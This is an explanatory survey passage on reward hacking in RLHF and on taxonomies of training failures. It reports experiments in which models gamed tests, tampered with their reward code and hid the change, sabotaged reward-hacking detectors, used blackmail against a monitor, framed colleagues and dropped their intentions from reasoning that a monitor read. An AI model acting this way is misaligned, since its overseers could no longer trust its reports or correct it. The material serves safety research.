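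Some readers accepted this account of how loss functions work but drew a more pessimistic conclusion. If the loss doesn't determine a model's goal, developers may have less control over the result than they thought. Others wanted a concrete training design, and suspected that any such design would still need accurate rewards on new inputs to keep the model's values from drifting. Turner criticizes plans that aim for an AI devoted to a flawless objective, but he doesn't reject every use of the terms.

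The helpful errors that Shang and colleagues studied support part of his case, since they show that the best reward for training need not rank every response correctly. But the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured didn't require the policies to have reward as their goal, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable whatever the policy's goal is. A developer who accepts an imperfect reward must therefore still stop training in time or correct the reward as the policy changes.

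## Experiments in which one type of failure leads to the other

Shen and colleagues warned that a wrong objective and a wrongly learned goal could each lead to the other. Since 2024, several teams have tested whether a wrong objective leads to a wrongly learned goal. They train a language model on tasks with an exploitable reward, then observe it in situations where bad behaviour was never rewarded. If the model exploits the reward, the objective was wrong. If its behaviour then changes in the unrewarded situations, it seems to have learned a wrong goal.

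The second label doesn't fit perfectly, because Shah and colleagues reserve goal misgeneralization for models whose training feedback was correct, and in these experiments the feedback was deliberately faulty. Under a definition that considers only the training feedback, the whole sequence would count as outer misalignment, even though no reward favoured the behaviour that appears at the end.

### From flattery to tampering

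Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and trained it further on a series of tasks it could game. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and the later ones rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In a final task, which they used only for testing, the model had access to the code that computed its reward.

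The training tasks had faulty rewards, and the resulting failure spread to the final task. After training on the full series, the model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also altered the tests that might have revealed the change. The original helpful model never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, it would be expected to do so about 137 times. Repairing the rewards afterwards, by retraining the model not to game the early tasks, made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

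McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the series with GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model that OpenAI had already trained to be harmless and honest. With the original training method, they saw no reward tampering. They stopped two of the three runs after the second task because the model produced too few successful exploits of the third task to train on. They then let the model see its reward and reflect on it before trying again, and trained it on the successful attempts. With this method, two of three runs produced a few cases of tampering.

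Reflection also led models to exploits without any training. On one of the checklist tasks, GPT-4o mini never found the exploit in 10,000 separate attempts, but found it in 2% of sessions where it could reflect and retry. More capable models found it in up to 97%. Because feedback within a single session can be enough to produce an exploit, seeing one in a test is weak evidence that the model learned a goal in training.

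### Harmless exploits

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models without a reward. They wrote more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the stated evaluation method on small, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models to imitate these answers, and trained comparison models on ordinary answers to the same requests.

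The experiment only simulates a wrong objective, because the models copied exploits that the researchers had written instead of discovering their own. But the trained models did go on to game unfamiliar tasks and prefer graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also gave harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down, although none of the training examples involved either. The smaller models showed less of this wider misbehaviour. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) cautiously summarizes the result as training on low-stakes exploits generalizing to new exploits and, in some cases, to unrelated harmful behaviour.

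A model that games unfamiliar tasks may have learned to pursue high scores. Giving users harmful advice doesn't raise the score, so it suggests that training changed something broader, such as the kind of assistant the model imitates.

### Real coding environments

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model information about several exploits, either through synthetic documents (invented articles added to its training text) or hints in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a program that ran tests to determine the reward. The training took place in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models and knew to be vulnerable.

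The objective was wrong because it rewarded the model for passing these tests without solving the problem, and the model learned to exploit this almost everywhere. Its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour rose at about the same time. According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, the model also cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, though no reward had ever favoured sabotage or the other unrelated misbehaviour.

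Some of the evidence concerns the model's reasoning instead of its actions. CyberScoop describes a scenario in which a hacking group offered to free the model from its constraints if it built a backdoor. The model refused, but in its written reasoning it weighed the lost opportunity against the risk of being caught. Someone who classified the model by its actions alone would count this as a success.

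### Replications in 2026

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that a correct program would fail and only an exploit would pass. As in one version of the Anthropic experiment, the prompt included hints about the exploits. For comparison, they trained the same model in an environment with the loopholes closed.

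The misalignment score combined ten measures. For eight of them, an AI auditor held conversations with the model and an AI judge rated those conversations. The other two measured how often the model used blackmail to stop a monitoring system and how often it invented a violation to incriminate a colleague.

| Training | Exploits at the end of training | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | None | Low |
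| Exploitable tests | Nearly 100% | 0.25 to 0.36 in individual runs |
| Exploitable tests, with an instruction permitting exploits | Frequent | About as low as in models that never learned to exploit |
| Synthetic documents approving of exploits, then exploitable tests | Nearly 100% | 0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs |

Other attempts have been less successful. An earlier replication with open models from two families reliably produced exploits but produced wider misalignment only inconsistently. When the models learned about the exploits only from hints in the prompt, the highest average across the misalignment tests was 6.4%, and most of that came from the test about framing a colleague. Runs that combined hints with synthetic documents reached up to 14.8%, again mainly because of that test. Another team gave its models no hints or documents and let them discover a wide variety of exploits.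 The models used these on some unfamiliar tasks, but training added essentially no wider misalignment. The team suspects its models learned a set of techniques instead of a general disposition.

Some experiments didn't produce enough of the first type of failure to test whether it leads to the other. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes reinforcement learning runs in which the gap between the exploitable reward and a more secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from programs that weren't exploits but had bugs the weaker tests missed. The researchers couldn't get high rates of exploitation this way, so they turned to fine-tuning on examples of exploits.

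Exploiting a reward does not always lead to broad misalignment. In these experiments, misbehavior spread widely beyond the exploit in some cases, narrowly in others, and hardly at all in others. The experiments used different models, exploits, training methods and tests, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

### Permission to exploit

Changing the instructions given during training can change how much one type of failure leads to the other. MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the system prompt during training that described exploits as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time, but wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against exploits led to far more misalignment.

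The proposed explanation is that the model learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour. Rewarding it for cheating against instructions would therefore also make it more likely to lie and sabotage. If the instructions permit the exploit, using it is a way of following them, so rewarding it would not have the same effect.

In the reward *r*(*x*, *y*), the prompt *x* changes while the response *y* and its score stay the same. The test program doesn't read the permission in the prompt, so nobody could predict the difference from the reward alone. A developer who sees only a wrong objective would recommend better tests. That is good advice, but the developer could also try to change what the model learns from the existing tests.

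One objection to this interpretation is that permission may change whether the feedback is correct, even if the program that computes the reward stays the same. A reward for an exploit contradicts a prompt that asks for working code but matches one that asks only for passing tests, by any means. On that view, the changed instruction does repair the objective. The designers still want working code, though, so the repaired feedback matches the request but not what they want. As in Shah's quiz, the label depends on what counts as good feedback.

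Jose and Stastny also tested whether developers could give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploits as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model then defended this view even when challenged, and rated its own exploits more favourably. Yet once it learned to exploit the tests, it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Other documents, which linked exploiters with judging actions by their consequences, did have the intended effect: the model gave more answers that judged actions this way after it learned to exploit. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than they can override an existing one. A model's stated approval of exploits is therefore a poor predictor of what it will learn from them.

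### How far the permission reaches

Permitting misbehaviour during training might prevent a model from learning it, or might only tie it to a prompt that later tests leave out. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a clear example of the second. Two small Qwen models trained with a prompt sentence pointing to a loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence, the exploits almost disappeared, although the models had not lost the ability to exploit the task.

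*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work that attributes part of the method's effect to this kind of conditioning, which can occur with any fixed training prompt. It also cites a finding that statements resembling the permission can trigger misalignment even when they mean the opposite. If so, a model that looks safe in ordinary tests could still misbehave when a user happens to write something similar.

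The method doesn't always stop exploits either. In a coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a countermeasure exploited the grader in 49.8% of cases under a prompt that matched training. Permission reduced exploitation only partially and inconsistently. Jose and Stastny note that one earlier replication found no measurable benefit from permission. Even so, Anthropic has used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

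Prohibiting exploits has also had mixed results. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced exploits in four open models but did not prevent them. The team that found almost no wider misalignment also tried emphatic prohibitions partway through training. Exploits became less common for a while and then returned, again without wider misalignment. The harm that MacDiarmid and colleagues found from strict warnings may therefore depend on the model or on how it learned about the exploits.

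### One chain or one root cause?

One interpretation of these experiments is that the two types of failure are stages of a single causal chain. A faulty reward gives an exploit a high score, training reinforces the exploit, and the model then applies what it learned to other situations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an escalation from local shortcuts to deceiving or manipulating whoever evaluates the model. Distinguishing the two types is still useful because each stage can be addressed in a different way. Closing the loopholes prevents the exploit, and telling the model that the exploit is allowed can limit how far the behavior spreads to other situations, even after the exploit has become common.

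A rival reading is that the faulty reward is the root cause and the second label adds little. Wang and colleagues also offer some support for this view. They list goal misgeneralization among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it, and they trace all of these problems to the compression of complex human aims into a simple score. The experiment with closed loopholes supports this reading too. The same model, trained on the same problems, showed neither the exploits nor the increase in misalignment, which suggests that a developer who could find every loophole would not need to ask how exploits spread.

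The evidence fits the causal chain better than the view that the faulty reward explains everything. Telling models that exploits were allowed changed how much misalignment followed, even though the exploits continued, and replications with reliable exploits produced differing amounts of misalignment. Taylor and colleagues also found that misalignment spread when models learned exploits by imitation, without a faulty reward. Because nobody can count on finding every loophole, Anthropic described giving permission in The Decoder as a backstop for the exploits it misses.

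The labels fail as exclusive categories, because the sabotage in Anthropic's experiment has a cause of each type and would belong in both. They work better as two questions about the same failure: what did training reward, and what did the model generalize from it? Researchers can answer the first by examining the training environment, but the second requires a comparison in which the reward stays fixed and something else changes.

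### What carries over to RLHF

None of these experiments trained a model to exploit a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The rewards came from programs or other automatic graders, except in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, which used no reward. Researchers deliberately built or chose exploitable environments, and often told the model how to exploit them. The synthetic documents can also distort the result. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, they raised one measure of misalignment before reinforcement learning began. AI judges did much of the scoring. The measured rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot trained with RLHF would behave this way.

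The type of exploit may also matter. Passing a test without solving the problem is recognizable as cheating, while an unnecessarily long answer breaks no instruction. If cheating spreads to other bad conduct because the model already links the two, a bias towards long answers should spread less, or in a different direction. These experiments don't test that prediction. Models also don't consistently recognize exploits as cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, and models often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

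Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and pretraining. The one trained mainly on example answers exploited tasks in 0.6% of cases, and the one trained with reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model did so in 13.9%. Their training differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback.

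The experiments still give RLHF developers a reason to test more widely, because RLHF also reinforces high-scoring responses. A developer who finds an exploit should check whether the policy's behavior has changed on prompts where the exploit doesn't increase the reward, and should record the instructions in the training prompts along with the scores. Correcting the reward model may not reverse what the policy has already learned.

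In one part of their work, MacDiarmid and colleagues used RLHF to try to correct the misalignment. The Decoder reports that this only partly worked, because the model behaved well in chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks. This result is closer to the original meaning of a wrongly learned goal than the sabotage is, since the feedback could be correct for every conversation it covered and still not change what the model did elsewhere. Unlike with the CoinRun agent, the bad behaviour came from earlier training, and RLHF failed to remove it.

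## Sorting by what is exploited or what breaks in training

In most of the experiments on how exploits spread, a program computed the reward without anyone comparing responses. If a taxonomy's first category is human feedback, that category is empty for such training. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 survey by sorting reward hacking by what the policy exploits. Other researchers sort by why a proxy stops tracking its goal, or by which part of the training process breaks.

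### Four levels of exploitation

Wang and colleagues call anything that scores responses an evaluator, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a program. They distinguish four levels of exploitation. In the hypothetical examples below, a model has to work out how many chairs are in 17 rows of 24. The right answer is 408.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Traits that raise the score without improving the response | Puts 408 in a bold heading and adds a decorative table |
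| Internal shortcuts | The evaluator's inability to tell sound reasoning from unsound | Guesses 408, then writes working that doesn't lead to it |
| Evaluator | A weakness of the particular judge | Adds that a mathematics teacher has checked the answer, because the AI judge gives credit for this |
| Environment | The files, tools or records that the evaluation relies on | Answers 398 and changes the stored solution to match |

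The sorting rule ignores where a weakness came from. An overlong answer belongs under surface features whether raters liked length, the reward model learned to favor it by accident or an AI judge shares the bias. The rule therefore groups cases that look unrelated when sorted by stage. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reward models that grade each step of a solution gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same. They also describe reasoning models that fill their working with repetitive self-correction. But a developer who knows only the level of a weakness doesn't know whether to change the raters, the reward model or the judge.

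Taxonomies put some problems in very different categories. Casper and colleagues placed the robotic hand that blocked the camera's view under human feedback, because its evaluators couldn't see enough of the scene. Wang and colleagues list camera tricks under the environment, because the policy changes what the evaluator observes. Both descriptions are accurate, and either could suggest the same fix, such as adding a second camera.

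According to Wang and colleagues, exploitation escalates through the levels as policies become more capable. But the level also depends on what a policy can access. A fairly weak agent can edit a solution file if it has the right permissions, which even a very capable chatbot can't do if it can only write text. A failure's level is therefore only a rough sign of how capable the policy is.

The distinction between surface features and the evaluator is harder to apply. Wang and colleagues reserve the evaluator level for policies that treat the evaluator as something to manipulate, which may not show in a single response. The remark about the mathematics teacher could be a habit that training happened to reinforce, or a tactic based on what the policy has learned about this judge. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a different judge, with different weaknesses, will grade its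 answer. The remark should persist if it is a habit, and disappear or change if it is a tactic aimed at the first judge.

### People, AI judges and programs

The same levels apply to all three sources of reward. With human feedback, the reward model reduces varied, context-dependent judgements to one number, and the policy can exploit traits that often won approval, such as an authoritative tone. AI feedback replaces those judgements with another model's approximation of them, which includes that model's blind spots. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem may be perfectly accurate, but it does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

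None of the ten entries that Casper and colleagues list under human feedback applies to a model trained only on program-checked mathematics, unless "human feedback" is broadened to include the people who wrote the program. Most of their entries under the reward model also need reinterpreting. Wang and colleagues' scheme still applies, because such a model can exploit shortcuts in reasoning or, if it has access, the checking program's files. Their scheme also needs no new category for training that combines a checking program with an AI judge.

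An empty category can be useful, because a developer can learn from it that hiring better raters can't help. It is a bigger problem when an AI judge has replaced the raters.

### Three forces and a hypothesis

Wang and colleagues explain all four levels by one account, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let *r*\* be the true value of a response and *r̃* the reward used in training. The proxy gap is the difference between them:

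$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

In these terms, reward hacking shifts probability towards responses that score higher on *r̃* but are worse by *r*\*. Three forces are proposed as causes. Compressing the goal into a score makes different behaviours look alike, so a valid proof and an invented one may earn the same reward. Optimization pressure then pushes the policy towards behaviours that the score wrongly favours, especially if they are easier to produce than good work. The third force is mutual adaptation, in which developers improve the evaluator, the policy adjusts to it, and the evaluator and policy may settle on shared blind spots.

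Wang and colleagues cite one experiment as an example of mutual adaptation. A monitor with access to a coding model's written reasoning caught more exploits than one that had access only to its actions. When researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept exploiting the tests.

The first step of this account has a gap: *r*\* is also a single number in the notation above, so reducing a response to one number can't cause errors by itself. Suppose the true value of an answer is its accuracy minus its padding. A score that measures only accuracy loses information, because it is the same for a padded answer and an equally accurate concise one. A score that adds points for padding distinguishes the two but ranks the padded one higher. "Compression" describes the first mistake much better than the second. Fixing the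 first requires measuring padding, while fixing the second requires correcting the weight on it.

Reward hacking also doesn't require mutual adaptation, since Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization against reward models that stayed fixed throughout each run. This leaves compression and optimization pressure to explain the basic effect, while mutual adaptation is one reason repairs may fail.

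Wang and colleagues call the account a hypothesis but also describe reward hacking as an "inevitable consequence" of optimizing under these limits. A test would have to vary one force at a time. Researchers could collect detailed judgements on several qualities, combine them into progressively coarser rewards, and train the same policy on each for the same length of time. The coarser rewards would need to agree with the detailed judgements equally often on ordinary responses, so that compression isn't confused with inaccuracy. If the coarser rewards didn't lead to more hacking, that would be evidence against the first part of the hypothesis. Similar comparisons could vary the amount of training and whether the evaluator is retrained.

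Existing results support parts of the account but do not rule out other explanations. For instance, combining several reward models reduces overoptimization, but it would also do so if the individual models simply made different random errors. A result on generative reward models is less favourable to the account. Versions that reasoned before judging did better on held-out comparisons, but this advantage shrank and often reversed once policies trained against them, so a more elaborate evaluator is evidently not always harder to exploit.

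The three forces also organize familiar remedies: scoring several qualities reduces compression, a KL penalty limits optimization, and fresh comparisons keep the evaluator up to date. For agents that tamper with their environment, Wang and colleagues recommend sandboxes whose reward signal the agent can't alter. This precaution is sensible, but it restricts the agent's access and doesn't clearly act on any of the three forces.

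### Why the proxy fails

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It sorts failures by why a proxy fails, whereas Wang and colleagues sort them by where the policy exploits the proxy.

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random error, and selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the quality of responses averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a reward model adds independent errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 10. If both follow the normal distribution, the expected quality of a response with score *m* is

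$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = 50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2 + 10^2}\,(m - 50)$$

A response that scores 80 therefore has an expected quality of 65, and luck accounts for the other 15 points. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, its expected quality would be 74. With the original errors, a response that scores 60 has an expected quality of only 55, so choosing the highest score is still the best policy even though high scores overestimate quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to handle, since a Bayesian calculation like the one above corrects the estimate.

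The conclusion depends on very large errors being rare enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavy optimization depends on how often such errors occur. It calls Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. For example, a reward model might score 999 responses in 1,000 exactly but give the remaining one a score of 200 whatever its quality. The highest-scoring of ten responses will usually be a good one, with an expected quality of about 65. The highest-scoring of 10,000 will almost certainly be a misjudged one, with an expected quality of 50, no better than a random choice. If only gibberish triggers the error, picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worse than choosing at random.

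The extremal variant occurs when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a reward model trained on answers of 50 to 300 words may learn that more detail is better, and the policy then writes 3,000 words. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The model may have learned too simple a rule that worked only within the observed range, or the relationship may change beyond some boundary, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

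In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. Choosing the longest of several naturally written answers might still find an informative one, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. A developer could check for this problem by lengthening answers while keeping their content fixed. Gao and colleagues expected the causal variant to look much like the regressional one in their experiments, so overoptimization curves alone wouldn't reveal it.

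The adversarial variant involves another agent with goals of its own. In the usual example, the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 experiments to capture this variant because their models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that were.

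Whether a trained policy counts as such an agent is debatable. If it does, much of reward hacking resembles cobra breeding, since training rewards the policy for raising the measure. If the policy is only the thing being optimized, the same behaviour could be regressional, extremal or causal. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it is defined by agents while the other variants are defined statistically. Its author was less sure of the second objection and later came to accept the mismatch. Manheim and Garrabrant write that an agent can cause problems through any of the other variants, and that the variants often occur together.

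Their scheme is most useful for choosing between remedies. If an overlong answer results from random scoring errors, a more accurate reward model will help. If the policy has moved outside the range of the training data, a stronger KL penalty or new comparisons should help. If length and quality only share a cause, developers need data in which the two vary separately. Wang and colleagues would classify all three cases under surface features.

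### Injecting faults on purpose

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, defined 16 types of fault in reinforcement fine-tuning, which includes RLHF, and grouped them into five families. To test whether a diagnostic system could identify the faults, they altered a training program so that it could cause each type, for example by inflating rewards or corrupting observations, while a model learned an arithmetic-style task.

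The resulting benchmark contains 320 training runs with conspicuous faults, 448 with subtler versions of the same faults and 11 normal runs. The faults varied in strength and could start late, build up gradually or come and go. The diagnostic method used records of the training process, such as the reward, KL divergence, response length and entropy (how varied the policy's choices are). These records were not labelled with the fault the researchers had injected.

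| Family | Injected faults | Diagnosis score, easy | Diagnosis score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards; rewards near zero; reward hacking | 95.7% | 52.6% |
| Generated text | Empty, repetitive, overly short or overly long responses | 89.1% | 42.6% |
| Optimization | Runaway KL divergence; frozen updates; rapid loss of variety | 95.5% | 48.7% |
| Credit assignment | Wrong or unstable estimates of an action's value; delayed rewards credited to the wrong step | 88.3% | 39.3% |
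| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls; corrupted observations; episodes that end wrongly | 88.7% | 67.6% |

These are F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's diagnoses that are right with the share of actual faults it finds. Averaged over all 16 types, the method reached 85.5% on easy faults and 42.2% on hard ones. The family scores use a different average and come out higher, so they are better for comparing families than for judging overall accuracy. Random guessing among 16 equally common types would be right about 6% of the time. The training records therefore contain information about the type of even subtle faults, but not enough to diagnose it reliably.

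The new method accounts for only part of these results. A much simpler method, which labels a run according to the most similar known runs, averaged 89.7% across the families on easy faults, compared with 91.5% for the new method. The gap was wider on hard faults, where the simpler method averaged 34.5% and the new one 50.2%.

Zhang and colleagues also report F1 scores for detecting whether a run is faulty at all, 88.0% on easy faults and 73.9% on hard ones. A rule that called every run faulty would score higher, about 98%, because the benchmark has so few normal runs. The method's advantage over that rule is that it rarely raised false alarms, but 11 normal runs are too few to estimate its false alarm rate reliably.

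Injecting faults deliberately tests a taxonomy in a way that a literature survey can't. The true cause of a reported failure is usually unknown, so nobody can check whether a survey put it in the right category. Researchers who inject a fault know the cause and can count how often a method identifies it correctly. If the method keeps confusing two categories, the method may be poor, or the records may lack the information needed to tell them apart. In the latter case, a developer who has only those records can't use the distinction.

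The test has its own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs in which the injected fault had produced the expected signature, which makes the test easier by removing the cases where a category would be hardest to recognize. They also used only one kind of task, and real failures can be more complicated. Their list mixes causes with symptoms, so an ordinary length bias would count both as reward hacking in the reward family and as long responses in the family for generated text. The benchmark labels each run by the fault the researchers injected, but a developer diagnosing a real failure would have to choose between the two categories.

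Knowing a fault's category didn't reliably lead to a repair either. Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent adjust the training settings according to the diagnosis. The fault became less severe in 46% of cases, but the median case became about 6% worse. The agent did best on tool and environment faults, where 73% of cases improved. For reward faults, 40% of cases improved and the median case became 63% worse. Some diagnoses may have been wrong, and changing the training settings may be a poor way to repair a faulty reward.

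### Categories drawn from observed exploits

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) started from models' behaviour rather than from injected faults, which are limited to those someone has already thought of. They gave three frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI command-line tasks and told them to look for ways to pass the automatic checks without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials on 1,860 tasks, followed by a more thorough search of the promising ones, produced 331 tasks with confirmed exploits and 3,632 records of models exploiting them.

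They sorted these records into 11 categories. The largest, with 2,243 records (62%), covers hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic. Others include invented outputs (1,071), loopholes that satisfy the wording of a task but not its purpose (849), reading the checking program or its answer key (529) and replacing system programs (428). The smallest, with 38 records, covers models that present an exploit as legitimate work.

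A record can have more than one label, and the counts add up to 6,447 labels, almost 1.8 per record. This suits exploits with several parts. For example, a model might read the answer key and then write a program that prints the right output, so one label describes how it got the information and the other describes what it submitted. Because of this overlap, the categories' shares of the exploits add up to more than 100%, and someone who wants to know which weakness to fix first still has to decide which part of an exploit was essential.

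The approach can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated, but there is no independent record of the right category, so it has no equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' accuracy score. The frequencies also provide little evidence about training, because Bercovich and colleagues prompted the models to cheat, and a common category may just be the easiest way to comply. The tasks provide a different kind of evidence, because each one contains a check that a model can pass without doing the work.

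### Failures without an exploit

None of these schemes has a proper place for faults in the question developers ask raters. Suppose a company wants short, practical answers but asks raters which of two answers is more thorough. The raters answer correctly, the reward model learns their choices, and the policy writes long answers. Wang and colleagues' levels would place this next to padding, although the policy delivered what the raters were asked to look for. Goodhart's law also fits poorly, because it describes a measure that stops tracking the goal, and thoroughness may never have tracked what the company wanted. Zhang and colleagues' categories would capture only the length of the responses. The obvious fix, asking a different question, is much easier to find in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey, which treats the type of feedback as a separate part of the process.

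A policy can also learn the wrong goal from correct rewards without exploiting anything. In the CoinRun agent's training levels, the proxy gap was zero, so there was no error to exploit. Zhang and colleagues do include failures that exploit nothing, such as frozen updates, but these are breakdowns that leave traces in the training records. The CoinRun agent's records would probably have looked normal until someone moved the coin.

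## Sorting by whose values are learned and how they are combined

One group of critics thinks RLHF's most serious problems come from decisions developers make before training starts. Developers decide to treat preferences as a stand-in for values, and they choose whom to ask and how to combine the answers. These critics sort problems by which of the assumptions behind those decisions fails, rather than by which component of the training process breaks. For example, a company might ask raters which answer is more thorough and then dislike the long answers it gets, even if every part of the training process worked.

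### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe most alignment research as "preferentist" and divide the view into four assumptions.

| Assumption | Objection | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People act roughly as if maximizing a utility function that represents their preferences | People make systematic mistakes, and one number may not capture values they can't weigh against each other | Models of limited reasoning; several objectives instead of one |
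| Rational agents maximize expected utility, and AI systems should meet that standard | Rationality doesn't require it, and it doesn't rule out unacceptable preferences | Systems whose preferences are coherent only within a limited task |
| An AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change and depend on context | Standards for the system's role, such as those of a good assistant |
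| An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Combined preferences may not match people's welfare or what is morally acceptable | Standards that the affected people agree on, with different ones for different systems |

A problem belongs under the assumption it violates. The first assumption fails if the wording of a question sways a rater, the third fails if a user wants one thing tonight and another next year, and the fourth fails if users disagree with each other. The second assumption is more about the design of AI agents than about feedback.

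RLHF relies on the first assumption when it fits the reward model. A common model of human choice, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. It allows for random mistakes but not for systematic ones, such as those caused by how a question is framed. Developers could try to learn people's biases along with their preferences, but more than one explanation fits the same behaviour, including, in theory, that a person is trying to get the opposite of what they want.

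Problems can arise even when a rater is consistent. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near a sick parent, and a rater has to choose between two answers. The rater may have no common scale for career and family, but the reward model will still score one answer higher by some amount. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that reward learning suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs.

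Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards for their roles instead of people's preferences. Someone would still have to turn those standards into training data, perhaps by asking raters which of two answers a good assistant would give. This might change the question raters answer more than it changes the algorithm. That could still matter, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse judgements about one standard with people's overall preferences.

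Their criticism also applies to the division between wrong objectives and wrongly learned goals. They note that researchers usually describe goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between the utility function a system learned and the one people intended. If no utility function captures what people want, there is no intended function to compare the learned one with.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI systems. A system that satisfies expressed preferences may be respecting its users, or it may have changed what they want. For example, a chatbot could get users accustomed to long answers and then earn high ratings for writing them. The stage taxonomy's joint training category covers policies that change the data but not those that change the raters.

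### Three honest groups

The fourth assumption can fail even if everyone has clear, stable preferences. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three responses. One group ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and the last ranks C over A over B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each rater's ranking is consistent.

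Developers now collect equal numbers of comparisons for each pair and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model. At the best fit, the wins that the model predicts for each response must match its actual wins. For A, this means

$$\sigma(r_A - r_B) + \sigma(r_A - r_C) = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$$

and the equations for B and C have the same form. Equal scores solve all three, since σ(0) is one half, and no other differences between the scores fit better. The reward model therefore predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair actually splits two to one. Its average loss is 0.69, while a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.64. More data would not close that gap.

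Equal rewards also leave the policy's starting probabilities unchanged. If the starting model writes A 80% of the time, the ideal trained policy does the same, even though two thirds of raters prefer C to A. If developers never compare A with C, the reward model instead scores A above B by ln 2 and B above C by the same amount. It then predicts that 80% of raters would choose A over C, although only a third would.

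It is hard to say which stage is at fault, because the raters are honest, the reward model fits as well as it can, and the policy is optimal for its reward. Casper and colleagues put this kind of problem under the reward model, in the entry on a single reward function for a diverse society. This follows their rule, since good feedback still produces a poor reward. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) supports this placement by proving that a reward model fails to represent a group's preferences if and only if they contain a Condorcet cycle.

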